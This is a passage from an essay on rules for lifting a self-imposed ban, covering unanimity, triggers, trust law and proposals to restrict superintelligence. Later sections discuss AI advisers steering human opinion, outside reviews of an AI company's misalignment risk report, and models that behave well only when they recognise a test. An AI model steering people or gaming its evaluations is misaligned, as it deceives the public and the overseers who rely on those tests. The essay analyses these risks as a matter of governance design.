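Besides affecting bargaining, requiring unanimity changes how often a group reaches the right answer. Suppose a panel of nine decides whether to lift the ban. Each member votes for release with probability 0.8 if release is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, independently of the others. If release is right, at least six members vote for it 91% of the time, but all nine do so only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If release is wrong, at least six vote for it about 0.006% of the time, and all nine do so about once in a billion votes.

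Unanimity therefore prevents most correct releases to reduce a risk that was already tiny. A unanimous panel would lift a mistaken ban 91% of the time only if each member recognised the mistake 99% of the time. If repeated votes were independent, the panel would have about a 76% chance of lifting a mistaken ban within ten attempts, but a member who refused last year will probably refuse this year for the same reason.

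Requiring unanimity is much more useful if somebody has captured part of the panel. The table shows the chance of lifting a sound ban when some members are certain to vote for release and the others still judge independently.

| Members captured | Six of nine must agree | All nine must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | Less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.1% |
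| 8 | 100% | 10% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

A persuader who reaches six members controls a panel that needs six votes, but has only a 0.1% chance of success if all nine must agree. The last row describes common-cause persuasion, where one source of influence moves everybody. Let c be the probability of this when release is wrong, and f₀ the probability that independent members lift a sound ban by mistake. The overall probability of wrongful release is then

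f = c + (1 − c)·f₀

If c is 20%, f is about 20% under both rules, because f₀ is close to zero in each case. Unanimity protects against someone who can win over only part of the panel, but it offers almost no protection when all nine members can be won over, as could happen if they all consult persuasive AI advisers.

In the running example with H = 100, refusing release has an expected loss of 4.0. If the members are independent, the loss is about 0.3 when six of the nine must agree and 3.5 when all nine must. If there is also a 20% chance (c) of common-cause persuasion, the losses rise to 12.3 and 15.5. Both rules are then much worse than refusing, and unanimity is worse than the six-vote rule because it still blocks most correct releases. Unanimity does better than refusing only if c is below about 0.9%, while the six-vote rule does better up to about 6%. Even if the persuader were just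 as likely to sway the whole panel when release was right as when it was wrong, the losses would be 12.3 and 14.8.

### When a unanimous vote is suspicious

The Sanhedrin, the ancient court described in the Talmud, tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges and acquitted the accused if every judge voted to convict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains this rule as a defence against capture. A ruler who controls the whole bench can easily produce a unanimous conviction, whether or not the accused is guilty. A single vote to acquit is evidence that the judges were free, which makes the other judges' votes to convict strong evidence of guilt.

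In Dewan's model, each of n free judges is right with probability p. If k of them, but not all, vote to convict, the vote multiplies the odds of guilt by (p/(1 − p))^(2k−n). With nine judges who are each right 80% of the time, an 8–1 vote multiplies the odds by 4⁷, or 16,384. If there is also a 20% chance that somebody controls the entire bench, a 9–0 vote multiplies them by only about 1.5. Even a roughly 1 in 130,000 chance of control would make the unanimous vote weaker evidence than the 8–1 vote.

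On the release panel, where c is 20% and the persuader acts only when release is wrong, a unanimous vote for release should lower confidence that the ban is mistaken from 40% to about 31%. An 8–1 vote for release would be almost conclusive evidence that the ban is mistaken. Members who all agree therefore have a reason to check where their arguments came from before they act.

Writing this into the treaty as a ban on unanimous release would be risky, because the Sanhedrin's rule works only if dissent is hard to fake. Two scribes recorded the judges' reasons, and the court reconsidered the case overnight, so a planted dissenter had to defend an opinion in detail and had a night in which to change sides. An AI adviser able to convince nine people could perhaps leave one of them unconvinced with no extra effort, and an 8–1 vote would then be no evidence against manipulation. Dewan also limits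 the argument to captors who need a certain verdict against a particular person. After 2015 Poland's governing party needed only a reliable majority on the Constitutional Tribunal, and the dissenting judges kept dissenting.

The Sanhedrin's order of voting would be easier to adopt. The most junior judges voted first so that they could not defer to their seniors. Members of a release panel could write down their verdicts and reasons before hearing anyone else's, although this would not remove the influence of an adviser who had already spoken to them all.

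### Strategic voting

The panel calculation also assumes that members vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why they might not. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty. Suppose one juror privately thinks the defendant is innocent. If her vote matters, the others have all seen something that points to guilt, and their evidence together probably outweighs hers, so she may vote guilty against her own judgment. But the other jurors can reason in the same way, so their votes contain less information than she assumes.

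In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty just often enough that none of them can do better by changing strategy. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the jurors see any evidence, each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, and jurors consider the two kinds of error equally bad. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model then predicts that a juror with evidence of innocence votes guilty 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises from 14% to 19%, although six jurors who voted on their own evidence would convict one only 0.07% of the time. The jury of six would still acquit a guilty defendant almost half the time.

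*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six. The experimenters picked one of two jars, one with 70% red balls and the other with 70% blue, and privately showed each participant one ball drawn from the chosen jar. The group then voted on which jar it was. One jar stood for guilt and the other for innocence, and under the unanimity rule the group could choose guilt only if everyone voted for it. When there was no discussion before the vote, participants whose ball pointed to innocence voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory had predicted 31% and 65%.

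Many participants voted against their own evidence, and did so more often in larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted. If everyone whose ball pointed to guilt voted guilty, the observed rates would produce a wrongful conviction about 17% of the time with three people and 7% with six. The risk would then fall as the group grew, whereas the model predicts it would rise. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. Because their participants were judging balls from a jar, the experiment is better evidence about the logic of voting than about how people treat a moral question.

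*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) argues that the model leaves out two features of real trials. Jurors can talk to each other, and if they fail to agree, the result may be a mistrial rather than an acquittal. With either feature added, jurors can have good reason to vote on their own evidence, and unanimity performs well again. A release panel could allow discussion, but it has no equivalent of a mistrial if a single objection keeps the ban in place. To create one, the treaty would have to require unanimity either to lift the ban or to keep it, and send the question to a new panel if the members disagreed. Discussion may not solve the problem either. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

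Strategic voting reduces the protection against partial capture. In the earlier table, a sound ban had a 90% chance of surviving when eight members were captured, because the ninth voted independently. If she sees that the other eight favour release and assumes they are honest and well informed, she will probably join them. In Dewan's model, an uncaptured judge in the same position resists because he knows the others may have been captured. A release panel should warn its members of this possibility, although the warning would also make them more likely to reject sound advice.

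### Three histories of holdout

When everyone must agree, one person can block everything, as happened in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Its *liberum veto* let any deputy stop the business of the Sejm, or parliament. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its term, and it broke up without finishing its work. Later deputies used the veto more freely, sometimes for bribes. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

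The veto let foreign powers influence the country by winning over a single deputy. In 1768 Russia, which benefited from the paralysis the veto caused, imposed a treaty in which Catherine the Great guaranteed it. Poland's constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto was only one of Poland's weaknesses, but it shows how outsiders who want to keep a mistaken commitment in place may need to capture only one member of a body that must agree unanimously to lift it.

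The United States bypassed its own unanimity rule. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, every state legislature had to approve any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to charge a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. A second attempt failed when New York insisted on conditions that Congress would not accept.

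The Philadelphia convention of 1787 then wrote a new constitution that would take effect in the states that ratified it once nine of the 13 had done so. Rhode Island joined only in 1790, a year after the new government began operating. Most Americans now think this turned out well. But a rule that blocks what most parties badly want may lead them to replace the rule, and a public steered into opposing a sound ban would be just as eager to do so. A written unanimity requirement may therefore give less protection than the panel calculation suggests.

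The United Nations Security Council has a partial unanimity rule. A substantive decision needs nine of 15 votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how veto gridlock has led to efforts to restrain the veto's use, particularly in response to atrocities. The veto normally prevents the Council from acting, but once the Council has imposed an open-ended measure, a permanent member can keep it in place by vetoing a decision to end it. The international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto.

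The clearest case was the near-total trade embargo that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The embargo had no end date, and ending it required a new resolution, so any permanent member could keep it in force with a veto. By the late 1990s Russia, France and China wanted to ease or end the sanctions, but the United States and Britain did not. The Council did let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and the first supplies arrived in 1997. It lifted the main embargo in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown Iraq's government.

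People still disagree about whether this was wrongful retention. Supporters thought the sanctions stopped Iraq from rearming, while critics pointed to the suffering of ordinary Iraqis. The release rule would have produced the same deadlock whichever side was right. The Council could have avoided it in 1990 by setting an expiry date or letting a specified majority end the embargo, much as the snapback clause on Iran later let a single state restore sanctions.

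### Two rules from trust law

Courts have long had to decide whether unanimous agreement can free people from a restriction that someone else placed on them for their own good. In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to trustees, who manage it for the beneficiaries. The settlor may want the trust to continue after the beneficiaries want it to end.

In the English case *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left shares in trust for Daniel Vautier, with instructions to let the income build up until Vautier was 25. Vautier asked for the property when he came of age at 21, and the court gave it to him. English law now lets the beneficiaries end a trust, even against the wishes of the person who created it, if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to the whole property, and all agree.

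*Claflin v Claflin*, decided in Massachusetts in 1889, reached the opposite result. A father had left his son money in three parts, payable at 21, 25 and 30. After turning 21, the son asked for all of it. Nobody else had a claim to the money, but the court refused because the father had intended his son to receive it gradually. Many American courts have since followed the rule that beneficiaries cannot end a trust early, even if they all agree, while one of its material purposes remains unfulfilled.

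Under the English rule, a unanimous public could lift the space ban in year 12 whatever the founders had intended. This respects the living, as Jefferson would have wanted, but the agreement would count in full even if advisers had steered people into it. Under the American rule, the public would also have to show that the ban's purpose no longer applied. If the founders adopted the ban to protect people from persuasion while they reflected, unanimous agreement would not be enough while the same advisers still influenced them.

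The American rule therefore suits a self-binding better, but it creates two new problems. First, somebody must decide what the purpose was and whether it has been completed, so a court becomes the custodian of the binding. Second, the founders' purpose may have been mistaken. If they wanted to keep the stars empty forever because they thought emptiness was sacred, a court applying *Claflin* would enforce that mistake. The rule works best when the treaty states a purpose that can be completed, such as keeping options open until people can test whether their advisers are steering them.

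### Who counts as everyone

Who holds a vote matters as much as the requirement that they all agree. Suppose the ban is mistaken and each of the 193 UN member states independently recognises this with probability 0.99. The chance that they all do is only about 14%. If all eight billion people have a vote and only one in a million refuses, there will be about 8,000 refusals, so requiring unanimity among individuals makes the ban permanent in practice. Governments could conceivably all agree, but a government can agree to repeal while millions of its citizens object.

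People who do not exist yet have a stake in the decision but cannot consent. Requiring their agreement would make the ban permanent, but the living could bargain away their interests if the rule ignored them. English trust law faces a similar problem, and the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 lets a court approve changes to a trust on behalf of children and people not yet born, generally only if the change benefits them. A space treaty could give a guardian for future people a veto over repeal, though choosing this guardian would raise the same problems as choosing any other custodian.

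Such a guardian would have a harder job than an English judge, who can ask whether a child will receive more money. Lifting the ban could change which people ever exist, and some might exist only because of a decision that harmed others. The guardian would need a view on whether creating additional happy people is a benefit, which is close to the moral question that originally divided people about the ban. A guardian who vetoed repeal whenever any possible person might lose from it would never approve any repeal.

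AI systems may also have interests of their own. Copying makes it hard to give them votes under majority rule, since a company could run a million copies of a system that favoured repeal. Under unanimity, the extra copies would achieve nothing, because everyone else would still have to agree. But a single AI voter could preserve a mistaken ban forever by opposing repeal, and its developer could have trained it to do so. The founders could hear evidence about the interests of AI systems without giving each one a veto. Humans could then ignore that evidence, though, and ignoring it would be a serious wrong if the systems had moral claims.

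The list of voters can also change during the ban. A state may split in two, or a settlement elsewhere in the solar system may become independent. If every new member receives a veto, an opponent of repeal can create another veto by sponsoring a breakaway state. If the list never changes, a state founded ten years into the ban is bound by a treaty it never signed and has no vote on lifting the ban.

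## Release when an independent check is passed

Votes, custodians and unanimity all make release depend on what people believe, which persuasive advisers can change. Ulysses's crew untied him because they had passed the island, not because he had persuaded them. A trigger is likewise a stated condition that, once verified as met, lifts the commitment or permits someone to lift it. Even a persuasive adviser gains nothing by arguing unless the condition is met or the adviser can get someone to report that it has been.

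### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger needs a *condition* definite enough to be true or false, a rule about what *evidence* counts, a *verifier* who examines the evidence, a *standard of proof*, and a *default* if the verifier cannot decide. If the founders of the space ban wrote that it ends once humanity can judge its advisers' arguments reliably, their aim would be sensible, but nobody could apply the provision.

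The founders might do better with a trial in which volunteers discuss factual questions with AI advisers, half of which secretly argue for the wrong answer. The condition is that the volunteers still reach the right answer 95% of the time. The evidence is the full transcripts of three such trials in different countries, and the verifier is a panel of statisticians. If the panel cannot agree, the ban stays and the trials are run again. An opponent of the ban could still manipulate any of these parts, for instance by choosing easy questions or getting friends onto the panel.

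The harms determine how strict the standard of proof should be. If p is the probability that the ban is mistaken once the evidence is in, lifting it is better than keeping it when p·E > (1 − p)·H, or p > H/(H + E). In the running example, with H = 100 and E = 10, the verifier should be at least 91% sure. If the two harms were equal, 50% would be enough. To raise the probability from 40% to 91%, the evidence must be 15 times as likely to appear if the ban is mistaken as if it is sound, the same ratio the custodians had to exceed.

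A trigger can fall short of that ratio because its condition is only loosely related to whether the ban is mistaken, or because the verifier misjudges whether the condition holds. In the table, the loosely related condition holds for 60% of mistaken bans and 20% of sound ones, and the verifier makes no errors. The closely related condition holds for 90% of mistaken bans and 1% of sound ones. When that condition is hard to check, the verifier confirms it 80% of the time when it holds and 10% of the time when it doesn't.

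| Trigger (illustrative figures) | Chance of lifting a mistaken ban | Chance of lifting a sound ban | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely related, easy to check | 60% | 20% | 13.6 |
| Closely related, hard to check | 73% | 11% | 7.5 |
| Closely related, easy to check | 90% | 1% | 1.0 |
| None, release refused | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |

Almost all the wrongful releases under the hard-to-check condition come from false reports. Using that condition as a trigger would do better than refusing release only if the verifier wrongly confirmed it less than about 4% of the time. The volunteer trial is fairly easy to check, but it measures how well people resist false factual claims, and the argument in year 12 is about morality, so the trial probably belongs somewhere between the first and third rows.

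### Release conditions in AI proposals

Three recent proposals would restrict superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and each includes some condition for lifting the restriction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence whose signatories want a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold. The following month Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026 the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill, which they summarise for the public in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

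| Proposal | Condition for release | Who would judge | How easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | Public support is easy to poll, consensus harder |
| Draft treaty | Suggestions only, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems | An executive council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | Partly, on weaker systems |
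| Sanders–Casar bill, pause on advanced AI | A federal regulator is running, with rules and a review process | Presumably the federal government | Easy |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban on superintelligence | None | Congress, by repealing the law | Not applicable |

Pollsters can already measure public buy-in. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the campaign's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But public opinion is also what AI advisers can sway most easily, so this condition gives little protection against steering by them. Scientific consensus might be harder to steer, although someone would have to decide who counts as a scientist and how many may dissent. Many of the people who know most about the subject also work for companies that would profit from release.

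The scientists would also be making a forecast about something nobody has built. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that researchers can try out alignment methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so, and humanity will have only one chance to test whether they do. A long record of success with weaker systems is evidence that the methods will work on stronger ones, but it cannot prove it.

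The draft treaty is far more exact about what it forbids than about when the ban would be lifted. States may not train an AI with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, and they need approval and monitoring above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a monitored facility, where inspectors can count the chips. Scher and colleagues leave the details of release open to debate and mention conditions that negotiators "may" include. The treaty would also allow sabotage and military strikes against violators, but a state that carries out a strike must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once they hold. The ban would last indefinitely, so the rule for lifting it should be at least as specific.

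Sanders and Casar chose the easiest condition to check, because anyone can see whether a regulator exists and has published rules. However, having a working regulator does not mean that advanced AI is safe. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The regulator would therefore have to judge safety case by case, and whoever appointed its leaders would have considerable influence over its decisions. This may still be the most practical of the three approaches, since officials can learn from each case, but the bill has little chance of passing the current Congress.

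Meeting the condition might also lift fewer restrictions than it appears to. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also outlaws any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that could lead to superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have claimed that current models can automate such research. If Reason is reading the text correctly, the most advanced models would still be illegal even after the regulator started operating and the pause ended.

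### Wei Dai's missing condition

Wei Dai thinks these proposals check the wrong thing. *The Long (Self-)Correction* takes up the objection to an AI pause: "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The usual answer is that developers need time to make AI safe. Dai replies that humans are not safe either, and cannot yet serve as builders or overseers of powerful AI, or as the models for its values. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, care a great deal about status without admitting it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible philosophical arguments. Dai argues that neither more time to think nor aligned AIs that sincerely helped people think would fix this.

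On this view, the ban should last until humans are competent to lift it. That seems right as an aim, and it fits the space ban particularly well, which the founders adopted because they distrusted later judgment. But it is awkward as a trigger, because someone has to judge when humans have become competent. One of the flaws on Dai's list is that people are badly calibrated about their own competence, so human judges would be likely to say yes too early. If AI advisers judge instead, the public has to trust the advisers again.

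Toby Ord, who popularised the long reflection, replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He was sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced, and was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. A verifier would have the same problem, because philosophers have not agreed on a test of philosophical competence or on a pass mark for one.

Dai answered that humanity might end the process early out of collective overconfidence, even if it had protected itself from every other risk. The release would then be wrongful even though nobody intended harm. Dai finds hope in the fact that humans have somehow made moral progress over very long periods and may continue to if nobody gains the power to derail it. That is a reason to wait, but it doesn't give a verifier any criterion for deciding when to lift the binding.

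### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a system meets that definition, and OpenAI would make the decision itself, even though it would gain by declaring that one did.

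In December 2024 The Information reported that a later agreement between the companies, made in 2023, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are much easier to check than intelligence, although forecasting what a system could earn still takes judgment. But the condition tested earning power rather than intelligence, so a very popular shopping assistant might meet it while a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might not.

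In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmation would end their revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but it could rule only if OpenAI chose to make one. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or explain what standard they would apply.

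The same deal gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, so the panel's decision now mattered much less. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed to new terms that continued OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that this ended the clause, which nobody had ever used.

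This was a sensible commercial decision, because a date is much easier to apply than a panel's opinion about intelligence. The companies had tried a declaration, a profit test and a panel before they settled on a date. But if two well-advised companies with a strong interest in clarity could not find a lasting test for AGI, the founders of a space ban should not expect to find one easily for moral maturity.

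### The whaling moratorium

Experts sometimes deliver what a ban's drafters asked for. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member governments set catch limits, voted to cut all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to review the ban using the best scientific advice, and by 1990 to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

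The commission's scientists then spent years developing a way to calculate safe catches from records of past hunting and estimates of current whale numbers. They tested rival methods in computer simulations covering a century of whaling, including cases in which the data were badly wrong. They unanimously recommended one, the Revised Management Procedure. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

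A year later the commission accepted the procedure but refused to use it until members also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Talks on that system reached an impasse in the 2000s, and the moratorium is still in force. Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and did the same.

The founding decision obliged the commission only to consider new limits. Setting them took a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes could keep the limits at zero. Many governments had come to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were, so the scientists' findings no longer mattered to them. The whaling countries felt that these governments had changed the condition after the scientists had met it.

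Whether this was wrongful retention depends on whether it is wrong to kill whales for profit, and counting whales can't settle that. Similarly, the founders of the space ban might make lifting it depend on how well people resist persuasion, but by the time people passed that test, many states might want to keep space unsettled for other reasons.

Some drafters build this gap into the text. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to halt the construction of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws achieving a list of aims, including federal review of AI products before release and no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and until one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. Meeting every aim would not be enough without that last provision. Congress could also repeal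 the moratorium at any time without meeting the aims, though the list could still influence the politics of release.

The alternative is a self-executing trigger, under which the ban ends as soon as the verifier reports that the condition holds. If the commission did make the whaling countries a promise, this would have kept it. But anyone who wanted the ban lifted would need to capture only the verifier, and nobody could stop a false report from taking effect. When wrongly lifting a ban is much worse than wrongly keeping it, as is probably true for the stars, it seems safer for a met condition to permit release but not require it. The founders should then say so openly, because states that sign expecting automatic release may leave when it does not come, as Japan did.

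### What a proof checker can settle

The best verifier would be one that no adviser could persuade, such as the computer proof checkers used in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

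A small program checked the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude or even read the proof. The program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and no amount of persuasion can get an invalid step accepted. People still have to check that the proof starts from standard axioms and that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, not an easier claim under the same name. Mathematicians can do that because the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof.

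Some conditions for lifting the space ban come close to this. Telescopes can show whether anyone has launched a fleet, inspectors can count chips, and statisticians can recalculate a trial's results from its transcripts. A hostile adviser could not change these findings by arguing, but it could design the instruments or tamper with the data, so the verifier would need equipment and records that the adviser had never controlled.

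The claim at issue in year 12 is of a different kind. Suppose the advisers wrote this argument in Lean: anyone who prevents a person from having a good life wrongs that person; the ban prevents a great many people from having good lives; therefore, the ban wrongs a great many people. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the premises. But the disagreement is about the first premise, particularly whether anyone can wrong people who will never exist. An adviser can steer its listeners without an invalid step, by choosing premises they find attractive and leaving out the ones that would trouble them.

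To illustrate the difference between learning a truth and being made to believe a falsehood, a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines someone trying to factorise an enormous number. After a century of calculation, he has found only two small factors. Someone else then gives him a much larger factor, which he can confirm by division. Finally, a hypnotist makes him believe that the number is 2 × 2. He is sure both times that he has learned something, but anyone with a calculator can see that only the first belief is true.

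Another commenter doubts that the comparison applies to values. A number has the same factors whatever method people use to find them, but on a view that goes back roughly to David Hume, the answer to a moral question is whatever we conclude through a process of reflection that we endorse. A moral proof checker could then check only the process. Philosophers who believe in independent moral facts can hope to check the conclusion itself, but they have not agreed on a way to do so. Whichever side is right, a trigger that requires a verified moral conclusion therefore has no verifier.

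Comparing the new conclusion with what people valued when they adopted the ban is a flawed substitute, because it could flag a justified change in values that should lead to lifting the ban. In the same discussion, a commenter suggests that if nearly everyone comes to hold values that the people of 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology has probably taken over. Surveys could check this without any help from an AI. But the commenter concedes that past civilisations using such a test might have locked in the obedience of wives to husbands.

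### Checking the adviser instead

If nobody can check the AI advisers' conclusion, the founders might let the ban end when an independent body certifies that the advisers are trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such a certificate might rest on. The company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and because it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Claude's review of the assessment, also included in the report, may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent.

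METR, the evaluation group whose escape clause Karnofsky quoted, published an outside opinion in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

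This verdict would lift a ban if the founders had required only that an independent evaluator agree the risk was low, but not if they had required proof that the models were aligned. METR agreed because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, which would be the wrong reason for release. Such models may be safe to use today, but the advisers of year 12 would be far more capable, and the ban exists because of what capable advisers can do to people's judgment.

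The admission about detection matters just as much, because a check that misses many untrustworthy advisers provides little evidence when it is passed. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator would report low risk for 95% of trustworthy advisers and 60% of untrustworthy ones. A low-risk report would then multiply the odds of trustworthiness by only about 1.6. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes. An adviser that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass a release test and then go back to steering.

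The terms of the review were also much weaker than a trigger would need. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a verifier for a civilizational commitment should not depend on the restraint of the company it examines.

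Better access is possible. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so the comparison is loose, but the reviewers with more access reached a finding that the company would probably have preferred to avoid.

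Outside review can also improve the evidence. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, the second of which accounted for changes that METR expected the company to make. This is good practice for a safety report, but it would be more worrying if passing the review triggered release from the binding, because a company could keep revising and resubmitting until the verifier was satisfied.

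Even a perfect certificate of alignment would not rule out an adviser steering people unintentionally. METR was considering hidden goals and catastrophic harm, but an adviser trained on users' approval may have learned to say what they found convincing. The founders would therefore need a separate test of how the advisers affect people's opinions, like the trial with the volunteers, and would have to repeat it for every new model. Checking the adviser is more feasible than checking its moral conclusions, but in 2026 it falls far short of the standard a self-executing trigger would require.

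### Changed circumstances and expert determination

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019) surveys legal tools for keeping agreements workable through the arrival of advanced AI. Two of them, both from contract law, can release a party even when the contract names no condition for release. A court may excuse a party when an unexpected event makes performance *impracticable*, as when a fire destroys the grain elevator that a builder has promised to repair. It may also do so when an event *frustrates* the main purpose of the deal. If a hotel owner pays a country club to admit his guests and the hotel burns down, he can stop paying.

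Courts do not grant either excuse just because a deal has turned out badly. A shipowner who agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price must still deliver it if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Someone who leases a petrol station still owes rent if new traffic rules make the business unprofitable. Both can still do what they promised, though at a loss.

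Frustration would cover a discovery that removed the space ban's purpose. If the founders imposed the ban because they thought settled star systems would be impossible to reconquer, and physicists later showed otherwise, a court might reasonably release everyone. The case in year 12 is different because people have reached a new view of the same facts, and these doctrines were not designed for that.

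Treaty law has a similar rule, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. The parties must also not have foreseen the change. This condition would probably defeat any appeal to the rule in year 12, since the founders adopted the ban because they foresaw that opinions would shift.

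A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach of the treaty brought about. If the space treaty forbade steering, this rule would stop a government whose advisers had manipulated the public from citing public opinion as grounds for leaving. But founders should not count on the doctrine for release. O'Keefe quotes the legal scholar Detlev Vagts as finding no court case in which a state had invoked it successfully, and no clear example in diplomacy.

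O'Keefe's main recommendation is that parties agree now to let others make some binding decisions later, with better knowledge, and set the standards for those decisions in advance. One way to do this is *expert determination*, in which a specialist gives a binding answer to a defined question. Businesses use it mostly for valuations and technical disputes, because it is usually quicker and cheaper than going to court. It would be suitable for deciding whether the three persuasion trials met the 95% mark, but not whether the ban is a moral mistake, because no profession has recognised expertise in that question.

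The practical advice on choosing an expert also applies well here. Parties should not name an individual years in advance, because she may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time they need her. It is better to name a body that will appoint someone, and to make sure that the body will still exist and be willing to act. Under the English practice that O'Keefe describes, a court cannot appoint a replacement expert, so the process may collapse, and whether the ban stood would then depend on the default.

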